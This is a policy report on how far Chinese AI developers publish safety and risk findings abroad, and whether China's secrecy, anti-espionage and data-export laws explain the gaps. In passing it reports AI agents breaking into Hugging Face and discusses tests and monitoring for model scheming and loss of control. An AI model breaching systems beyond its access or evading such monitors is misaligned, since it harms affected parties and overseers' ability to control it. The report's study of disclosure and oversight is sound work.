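# What Chinese AI developers have disclosed abroad about safety and risk, and how far secrecy and data-export law limits it

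## Which disclosures count, and which Chinese laws could block them

Chinese companies release much of the world's open-weight AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. They released nearly all of their notable 2025 models openly, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats the worldwide spread of these models as a matter for AI governance and safety outside China too.

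Chinese developers disclose far less about what their models might do wrong. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had a result published by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, and the newspaper does not account for the remaining 13.

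Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis, in calculating the percentage, did not credit a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests one model and ships it in eight sizes therefore scores one out of eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these figures and gave no comparable number for American developers. A company may also have run tests without publishing the results. The count does support the narrower claim that outside readers seldom see test results, and mostly see them after the model is released.

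Chinese developers may say little about risk because the state prevents them or because they have no duty to say more. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the laboratories' channels for disclosure as at the mercy of the government. Colville expects the contents of future technical papers to depend on decision-makers in each laboratory and on the Chinese leadership above them. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. A prohibition would be puzzling because developers release model weights abroad, and a foreign laboratory can measure many of a model's dangers from the weights alone. The law would have to block the test results while allowing the release of weights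 from which others could reproduce many of them.

Seven developers matter most for this question. Z.ai, a Beijing company called Zhipu AI until 2025, makes the GLM models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that its open GLM-5.2 drew notice in June 2026 for matching the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. DeepSeek surprised foreign observers in 2025 with R1, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls efficient and near-frontier. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, builds the Qwen models. Moonshot makes the Kimi series, and MiniMax makes a series that includes M2 and M3. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is also a large AI developer. The seventh, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a state-backed research institute. The SemiAnalysis count excludes it but includes the other six, along with Tencent,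 Baidu and StepFun.

### Five steps of disclosure

In this report, a disclosure is a statement about safety or risk that a foreign reader can obtain and attribute to a named developer. Disclosures differ greatly in what a reader can check.

General claims are the least informative kind of disclosure. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek states in its public document on how its models work and are trained that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Readers can confirm that DeepSeek made these claims and can hold the company to them later, but the claims give no information about any particular model. SemiAnalysis left such statements out of its count.

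The next step up is a description of a procedure. In the same document, DeepSeek says it uses specialised data when refining its models to bring them closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with some problems in its data. Someone abroad can then ask whether the method would catch a given fault and compare it with other developers' methods, but still doesn't know what the filters caught. A safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each risk level, also belongs on this step until the developer publishes results.

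A model-specific result is a published finding about one named model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how easily a crafted prompt gets round its safeguards. SemiAnalysis required a figure or a substantive conclusion on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. These results are especially useful when a model's weights are open, because a foreign laboratory can download the same model and repeat the test, provided the developer names the exact version and describes the test well enough. Nobody can recall open weights after release, so a result published two months later may inform users but comes too late to help outsiders judge beforehand whether the release was wise.

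Dangerous-capability results are findings about whether a model could cause severe harm by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or by escaping human control. They are harder to verify than a refusal rate. A developer may have good reason to withhold the test questions, since biology questions can themselves help someone make a weapon, and repeating the test takes specialists and a secure computing environment. Even so, a reader can see which risks the developer examined, compare the results with outsiders' tests, and ask whether the developer acted on what it found. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A developer that had published only cyber tests would not have met that standard.

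An incident report describes a past event, such as an agent reaching a network it was not supposed to access during training. Testing downloaded weights can't reveal such an event, because it happened once, on the developer's own machines. Readers can check the report only against another witness's account. Colville notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned of it from the affected party before OpenAI published its own account. In China, serious incidents must be reported to the authorities, but there is no matching duty to tell the public.

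The order depends on how much a foreigner learns from each disclosure about serious harm that would otherwise stay hidden, not on the quality of the work. A careful refusal test can be worth more than a sloppy biological one.

### State secrets and work secrets

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988. The legislature revised it in 2010 and in February 2024, and the current text took effect on 1 May 2024. In the English wording of Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), Article 2 defines a state secret as information that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that the authorities have identified by legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Sensitive information therefore becomes a state secret only when somebody with the power to classify it does so.

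Article 13 of the State Secrets Law lists the fields from which secrets can come, including defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology, and lets the national secrecy administration add others. Information in these fields can be secret only if leaking it could harm national security and interests. A finding that a model gives real help with a biological weapon could fit the science and technology category fairly easily, while a toxicity score would be a poor fit. The 2024 revision kept the original definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), and that definition is ambiguous enough to leave officials considerable discretion.

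A hierarchy of offices decides what is secret, under the Chinese text of the law in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). The national secrecy administration sets the scope of secrets, alone or with other central bodies (Article 15). Central and provincial organs, and bodies they authorise, may classify at all three levels of secrecy, while city-level organs may use only the lower two (Article 17). Within an organisation, the person handling a matter proposes a classification and a responsible officer approves it. If a lower-level body believes it has produced something only its superiors may classify, it must protect the material first and refer it upward at once. The national or provincial secrecy administration settles any doubt or dispute about whether a matter is secret (Article 25). The same offices decide this when investigators handle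 a suspected leak (Article 53), so a developer could in principle learn a document's status only after publishing it. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) summarises the implementing regulation, which has required bodies with classification authority to list secret matters since September 2024.

Everyone in China, including companies and citizens, has a duty to guard state secrets. The law's administrative rules apply more narrowly, to "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state organs and units that involve state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* interprets this as government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A private company that trains a chatbot for the market is not automatically covered, but one that does weapons research or builds classified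 information systems is, and Article 41 requires it to obtain a secrecy qualification before doing that work.

Article 35 requires bodies inside the group to review information for secrets before they release it. Article 37 covers cases where they provide state secrets abroad, or to foreign organisations inside China. It refers only to "relevant state regulations", whereas the 2010 text required official approval and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 36 complicates disclosure for anyone with large collections of test logs, because it covers data that become a state secret only when combined. If serious consequences follow, officials face penalties both for failing to classify what they should and for classifying what they should not (Article 58).

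If this law kept developers from publishing safety findings, the gaps in the public record should depend on the subject. Developers would routinely publish scores for refusals, toxicity and privacy, but not findings on cyberattack, biology and loss of control. Developers with classified contracts would publish less than purely commercial ones, and a state-backed institute might well publish less too. Chinese readers would see the same gaps as foreigners, because the law bars state secrets from Chinese journals as well as English ones. Some findings would come out late, after an authority had cleared them, and a few might be removed after an authority objected.

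In 2024, Article 64 brought a lesser category, work secrets, into the law. These are matters that organs and units produce or obtain while carrying out their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Separate rules govern how to protect them. Morrison Foerster sees the article as widening the law's scope, though other regulations already protected work secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* instead stresses that the law leaves work secrets to other rules, which bind mainly government bodies and not businesses at large, and traces the term to the Civil Servant Law of 2005. On either reading, the category depends on a public function or a link to state secrets, and the organ or unit concerned makes the first judgement.

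If work secrecy were the obstacle, material that had passed through a government office would be missing, while private companies would still publish tests they ran for their own purposes. The missing material would include test reports that an agency commissioned, a regulator's comments, and perhaps the regulator's copy of a company's filing.

### The Anti-Espionage Law

The revised Anti-Espionage Law, officially titled the Counterespionage Law in English, took effect on 1 July 2023. Until then, companies had worried mainly about secrets and intelligence. Article 4(3) now also covers "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", according to the text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). It applies to stealing or spying out such material and to illegally purchasing or providing it. The offender need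 not work for an intelligence service, and can be any overseas institution or individual, anyone they fund or instigate, or a Chinese organisation acting in collusion with them.

Article 4 therefore requires both a foreign counterpart and an unlawful transfer, but it does not specify what makes a transfer unlawful. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) notes that the revision left key terms undefined while giving the security authorities wider discretion. The state security organs run the investigations (Article 6). They may inspect a company's electronic equipment and demand its documents, and the company must cooperate. If a case may involve a crime, the secrecy administration determines whether the material is a state secret or intelligence (Article 38). The article assigns nobody the same task for the looser category of other documents and data, so the investigators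 presumably make the initial decision.

If this law were the cause of the silence, it should have reduced direct dealings with foreigners more than open publication. A company would still publish papers but would leave a foreign institute's questionnaire unanswered, or decline to give test logs to an evaluator in London, especially a government-backed one. Companies should have disclosed less after July 2023, and joint research with foreign partners should have declined first. The record would contain few formal refusals, because an undefined offence works mostly by making company lawyers cautious, and little of that caution is written down.

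### Important data and the rules for sending data abroad

The Data Security Law classes data as "important data" if its leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to send such data abroad. Companies can find it hard to tell whether they hold any, but provisions the regulator issued on 22 March 2024 do much to clarify this. According to Hunton's *New Era of Regulation for Cross-Border Transfers in China*, the provisions suggest that control now centres on important data and on operators of critical information infrastructure.

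Under Article 2 of the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, as translated by Hao (2024), companies must identify and declare important data under the relevant rules. But if no department or region has told them that the data are important, or announced this publicly, they need not apply for an assessment on that ground. A recommended national standard for classifying and grading data has applied since October 2024 (Legal60, *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers*), but under Article 2 an assessment on that ground still requires a notice or announcement from an authority.

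Other articles fill in the picture. Article 3 frees data from academic cooperation, along with data from trade and several other activities, from the export procedures, provided the data contain no important data and no personal information. Article 6 lets each pilot free-trade zone draw up a negative list, which the provincial regulator approves. A company in the zone may export anything not on the list without an assessment. Personal information has its own thresholds, and they matter for safety work because test logs can contain real users' conversations. For a company that does not run critical infrastructure, the count starts afresh each January:

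| Personal information sent abroad since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three export procedures |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Applications for an assessment go through the provincial office to the national regulator, and an approval lasts three years. Local offices can still intervene afterwards if they find a high risk. A table of test scores contains no personal information, so these rules would not apply to it unless an authority has designated the underlying data as important.

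If the important-data rule is limiting what developers disclose, the gaps in the record should match official designations. A notice or published catalogue should name AI test data, and findings of that kind should stop appearing once it exists. Companies that applied for approval should release results in batches after receiving it. Developers in different free-trade zones should disclose different things, depending on their zones' lists. If the personal-information thresholds are limiting disclosure, summary scores should circulate freely, while raw transcripts and incident logs should stay in China or be released with users' details removed.

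### The technology export catalogue before October 2026

China also controls the export of technology itself. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issue a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which first appeared in 2001 and was revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

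The controls apply when a technology that an exporter wants to send abroad matches an entry on the list. Other laws govern how officials review applications to export restricted technologies, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. The July 2025 revision, the last before the draft controls of October 2026, dealt with industries other than AI. It added technologies for battery cathodes, lithium extraction and gallium extraction, and dropped controls on traditional Chinese architecture, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

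An export control of this kind aims at know-how. If developers were withholding safety findings because of the catalogue, they should withhold weights, code and training methods first, since a foreign competitor could use those. Test scores should be among the last things withheld, because they don't show anyone how to build a model. Descriptions of how a developer made its model safer might be vaguer than the results. Changes in openness should match the dates of the catalogue's revisions and the technologies each revision added. A company that needed a licence should publish abroad only after receiving it, so its foreign release would come later than its Chinese one.

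## Pledges signed abroad and answers to foreign questionnaires

### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen signatories, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In a statement for the announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it imperative to develop robust safety measures. Singer reports in a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. He doesn't name them and warns against assuming that those that stayed away lacked interest.

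Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, which gave Zhipu about nine months. Under the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. One such threshold might be a model's ability to give an untrained person real help with a biological weapon. The companies also had to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

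Companies that signed the pledge agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". For Zhipu, the home government was the Chinese government.

The signatories promised to be open about how they carried all this out, but they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if revealing it would do disproportionate harm. They should still give the withheld detail to trusted actors such as their home governments. The text has no exception for national secrecy law and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

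Zhipu could probably have kept its promise to publish a safety framework without risking a breach of China's secrecy or data-export rules, because a framework doesn't need to include test results, user data or model code. The revised State Secrets Law took effect three weeks before the summit, so Zhipu's managers presumably knew the rules when they signed. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published its own framework.

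### How far the signatories kept their word

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, places both, along with Zhipu, among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. The list is undated and may be out of date, because it still describes the framework of Elon Musk's xAI as a draft, and xAI had formalised it by late 2025.

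All three Chinese signatories had therefore failed to deliver, as had some signatories from other countries. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had a framework on METR's list, counting xAI's draft. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing, and neither had Nvidia, which also joined late. Chinese law did not bind those four. The Chinese signatories still had a worse record than the others, but three companies are too few to conclude much from.

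More than a year after Paris, Z.ai said that it had not officially published a framework "(yet)". It was answering a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute sends these questionnaires to AI companies before grading them on safety, about twice a year, and published Z.ai's answer in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index would not include a framework released after that date. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

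Without a framework, the other promises are hard to check. Z.ai has given foreign readers no thresholds, no account of how it would choose them and no examples of an intolerable situation. It has continued to release models, including GLM-4.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. Outsiders can measure what these models can do, but they cannot test whether Z.ai has kept its promise not to deploy a model above the thresholds, because it has never stated them.

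Z.ai may have done better on the promise to share detail with its home government, though outsiders can't verify that either. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at the relevant government agencies for particular kinds of risk, such as biological or cyber risks. The institute also asked whether companies had a written policy of notifying outside authorities if a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they never released it. Z.ai appears to have answered that it would notify only the regulator. That answer implies some idea of what counts as an unacceptable risk, so Z.ai may have unpublished internal thresholds, but it may equally have picked the nearest option on a multiple-choice form.

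The institute asked each company whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, controllable and beneficial. Z.ai replied that it had such a plan internally. Asked why it had not published the plan, it wrote that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. Any developer might give this reason, and Z.ai did not mention the law. Its answer is the most direct evidence there is of why it has kept the plan private, but the evidence is weak, because a company that felt constrained by secrecy rules might not want to say so on a foreign questionnaire.

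### The domestic commitments of December 2024

Seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance that takes guidance from the same ministry led the effort. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as making this kind of commitment for the first time, which implies that Zhipu signed both these commitments and the Seoul ones.

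The two texts overlap considerably, and Singer finds identical wording in places. Both sets of signatories promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to have an internal organisation responsible for safety. Singer concludes that the Chinese drafters probably based their text on the Seoul one. He thinks Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international initiative shortly before joining the international one, as it did in 2023 before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

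The Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul commitments on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they specifically mention safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul commitments do not. But they don't centre on red lines as the Seoul commitments do, meaning risks that a company must not let a model pose and steps it will take if one does. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to lift the economy and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

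Singer's comparison does not settle what the Chinese commitments require companies to publish. He says they promote transparency about risks towards both the government and the public, but he mentions no duty to publish a safety framework and no deadline like the Paris summit. If the Chinese text contains neither, a company could keep its transparency promise with a paragraph in a technical report, or with a ministry filing that nobody abroad sees. DeepSeek's general statements about its safety tests might then satisfy the Chinese pledge, though they would fall well short of the Seoul one.

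In January 2025 Singer hoped that the domestic signatories would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. MiniMax and 01.AI signed them at some point. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed them by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, and companies may skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers in full, asks companies to leave out anything confidential, and does not check the companies' claims. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer for either of the last two editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025 and July 2026. DeepSeek did not reply for either edition, nor did Alibaba Cloud, the Alibaba division that the institute grades.

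Z.ai answered this foreign questionnaire twice, so fear of the Anti-Espionage Law did not keep it from replying. Some non-Chinese companies also left the questionnaire unanswered, Meta in 2025 and Mistral and xAI in 2026.

Z.ai's answers on outside testing changed between the editions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company had commissioned an independent organisation to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. "Independent" meant that the tester had no financial or governance ties to the company. Z.ai said it had, and named CAICT, which had looked at "General Safety Issues". That phrase could cover a test of whether the model helps with bioweapons or a check for rude language. OpenAI named several testers and said that one firm had examined biological capabilities, another cyber capabilities, and another whether the model schemed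 against its users.

Z.ai also said that its evaluator could publish its findings after the model's release without asking the company first. Anthropic and xAI reported that their evaluators could publish only after a company review, and Google DeepMind published its own summary. The reviewers praised Z.ai's policy in the 2025 edition. Z.ai's permission doesn't guarantee that CAICT can publish freely, though, because CAICT answers to a ministry that might object.

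In 2026 Z.ai answered no to the same question. The questionnaire still listed GLM-4.6, the model from the previous edition, as Z.ai's leading model, although the Future of Life Institute's graders were assessing GLM-5. Z.ai either released GLM-5 without the outside testing it had reported for GLM-4.6 or, if it was answering about GLM-4.6, contradicted its earlier answer. The institute had also begun to ask more closely about evaluators' ties to the companies, so Z.ai may have decided that CAICT no longer qualified. None of these explanations is flattering to Z.ai, and a foreign user would learn something about the model they had downloaded only if the first were correct.

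Z.ai gave the institute no information about whistleblowing. When asked in 2025 whether it had a policy to protect staff who report safety concerns, it chose "Prefer not to answer", which skipped the sixteen questions on the subject. In 2026 it chose "No changes since last year", which skipped them again. Foreign readers therefore cannot tell whether Z.ai has such a policy. Secrecy law seems an unlikely reason for withholding this, since the existence of a staff complaints procedure is far from being a state secret.

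Z.ai disclosed rather more in 2026 about models it uses internally, before or apart from any public release. This matters because staff may give a new model wide access to the company's own systems. Some companies' cells in the published table are empty, so it is not always clear which company gave which answer. Judging by the position of the answers, Z.ai has formal risk management for internal use, with looser requirements than for public release. It covers cyberattack, AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own ends) and a model's awareness of its own situation. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some work on threats from internal deployment, which supports this reading.

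Also going by position, Z.ai reported four safeguards for internal use:

- It runs protections against misuse, including cyber and biological misuse, while the model is working.
- It logs everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.
- It analyses all internal use for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by the model to act in the outside world.
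- It monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones.

If this is accurate, Z.ai has the kind of log it could use to write an incident report. The company did not say whether the monitoring had ever detected anything.

Z.ai claimed the most on emergency response, where it ticked all five measures that the institute offered. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and could quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities such as web browsing. It said it had tested both capabilities within the past year. It also claimed to have run a full live drill in that period, and to have a written emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, as well as the government contacts mentioned above. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other" and attached explanations or links. Z.ai attached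 nothing, so readers have no document to check its answers against.

Z.ai can roll back the version of an open-weight model that it runs on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Its emergency measures would therefore do nothing for many foreign users of GLM models, a further limitation that the questionnaire was not designed to detect.

Z.ai said its safety team, the Safety Center, has more than ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking crafted prompts and building classifiers. The Future of Life Institute had asked companies to list longer-term research separately, and Z.ai listed none. Z.ai also said that the version of its latest flagship model it released was the same one it had put through final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind could not say this about its own model.

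The institute also asked whether companies had deliberately trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks before release, to see how much harm it could do. This test is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it the same way. The answer in Z.ai's position reports partial testing for deception and autonomy, which would count as a dangerous-capability test on this report's scale. But Z.ai gave no result, so the answer counts only as a general claim.

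### The grades

For the index, outside experts use this material to give companies letter grades. In 2026, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains; in 2025, eight experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators. Reviewers grade companies by domain and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages their grades into domain scores, then averages those into an overall score, using the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

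| Domain | Z.ai, 2025 → 2026 | DeepSeek, 2025 → 2026 | Alibaba Cloud, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Current harms | D → C- | D+ → D- | D+ → C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- → D- | F → F | F → D- |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D → F | D+ → D- |
| Information sharing | C- → D | C- → D- | D+ → D |
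| **Overall** | **D (1.12) → D- (0.88)** | **D (1.02) → F (0.47)** | **D- (0.98) → D- (0.87)** |

Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade in either edition. DeepSeek failed in 2026, but so did Mistral and xAI, which are not Chinese.

The grades are based on the available evidence, and in most domains the company decides how much of it there is. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that runs excellent tests but keeps them secret will score much like one that runs none, and the grade is the same whether it withheld the results on legal advice, on an official's instructions or from lack of interest. The grades are therefore nearly useless for explaining why companies withhold information, but they are better evidence of how little the companies have disclosed.

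The current-harms domain depends less on disclosure than the others because much of it consists of scores on benchmarks that outsiders run. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- in this domain in 2026, better than Meta's D-. Both companies got an F for risk assessment, which suggests that they rank low partly because they disclose little about their tests. But the current-harms domain covers everyday failings such as giving harmful answers or leaking private data, so a decent score there gives little evidence about bioweapons risk.

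Z.ai's fall from D+ to F on risk assessment is consistent with the change in its answer about outside testing. But DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered the questionnaire, also fell to an F. The panel, which gained one reviewer and lost others between the editions, may have become stricter, or there may have been less evidence about the newer models. The lower grades are therefore not a reliable measure of how much worse the companies had become.

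Z.ai answered the questionnaire but scored only one hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so companies might reasonably question whether the next one is worth their lawyers' time. The reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but they thought that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. The Future of Life Institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese law so that they don't mark a company down merely for working under a different system. This may explain why Alibaba Cloud's grade for safety frameworks rose to a D- even though it had not published one.

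The institute's position slightly influences the index. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai did well on both.

### DeepSeek in Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much a developer discloses about the whole process of building a model, of which safety is only one part. A company earns one point or none on each indicator. The first fifteen indicators in CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* concern training data, and DeepSeek earned four points on them.

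It got those points for describing the source and purpose of its synthetic data (text written by a model), and how and why it filtered its training data. It got none for its main public datasets, its licensed sources, the pay and location of the people who wrote or labelled data, or the name of its web crawler. Somebody had asked for that name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and received no reply.

The technology export catalogue does not easily explain this pattern, since DeepSeek described some of its methods but left out the name of a web crawler. It even volunteered the embarrassing detail that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its own model might have learned indirectly. Ordinary commercial caution explains the omissions better, because a company that lists its datasets helps rivals copy its work and may give copyright holders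 a reason to sue. However, DeepSeek is not fully open about its methods, since it earned no point for how it carries out its filtering.

The Stanford entry draws on what DeepSeek had already published, including its research papers, privacy policy and a page describing how its models work. Much of the entry could therefore have been written without the company's help, and it doesn't show whether DeepSeek took part.

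### Other invitations from abroad

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties that took effect in August 2025 under the AI Act. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to consider signing it. By June 2026 none of the three had taken a public position. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed the full code, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

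Signing would have committed the Chinese companies to much more than the Seoul commitments did. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must provide a specification of how they intend a model to behave, and none of the three had published a detailed one. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. For a Chinese company, that could mean sending details of a failure on its own systems directly to a foreign government. The Anti-Espionage Law and the rules on important data would be a much more plausible obstacle to such reports than to publishing a safety framework. But the companies have not said that the law is their reason for not signing, and Meta also did not sign, although it faces no such law.

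The G7 countries run a reporting scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers complete a long questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the answers in full. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud submitted nothing, and the Future of Life Institute notes beside each name that the company is not based in a G7 country. The Chinese companies' absence is hard to interpret because Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are based in G7 countries, submitted nothing either.

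In October 2025, seventeen months after promising a safety framework in Seoul, Z.ai's Peng Zhang accepted an invitation to sign the institute's superintelligence statement. It calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed by June 2026, although a few of the companies' staff had. Signing disclosed nothing about Z.ai's GLM models, but it does show that the head of a Chinese AI company felt free to publicly support a foreign campaign against his industry's most ambitious goal.

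DeepSeek has been much more reserved, perhaps for a reason other than the law. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report from January 2025 that Beijing had instructed the company not to engage with the media without approval. DeepSeek staff have spoken at conferences since then. Its head of AI governance discussed ethical guardrails in September 2025, and the researcher Chen Deli warned at a state-backed event that AI would shake society by taking over people's work. The reported instruction concerned the media, and there is no evidence that it covered questionnaires or foreign codes of practice. Still, a company that needs approval to speak to journalists would probably hesitate to answer a foreign campaign group's questionnaire, even if the State Secrets Law allowed it.

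## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and test reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025. At that time, Z.ai had not yet published the framework it had promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

The laboratory published a report of tests on 18 models alongside the framework, and updated the tests in February 2026. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published a full set of results on cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks. The laboratory's tests cover all three, but they were run on other organisations' models, and the laboratory wrote the framework as guidance for developers in general.

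### The laboratory and Concordia AI

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, proposed a "45-degree law" in 2024, under which AI safety should advance in proportion to AI capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, cited the law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The laboratory organised one of the conference's main sessions with a Shanghai district government.

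The laboratory builds models as well as testing them. At the same conference it presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles inputs such as text and images. The laboratory gave the model extra safety training and claims that this led it to develop safety reasoning of its own.

Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, co-wrote the framework with the laboratory, and its technical staff contributed to the test report. It calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI, though that is a co-author's description. Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks the risks of models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

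### From a risk to a zone

The framework has six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, mitigating the risk, and governing the whole process.

The website for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* divides risks into four kinds by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, and includes a gradual decline in oversight as well as active resistance. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

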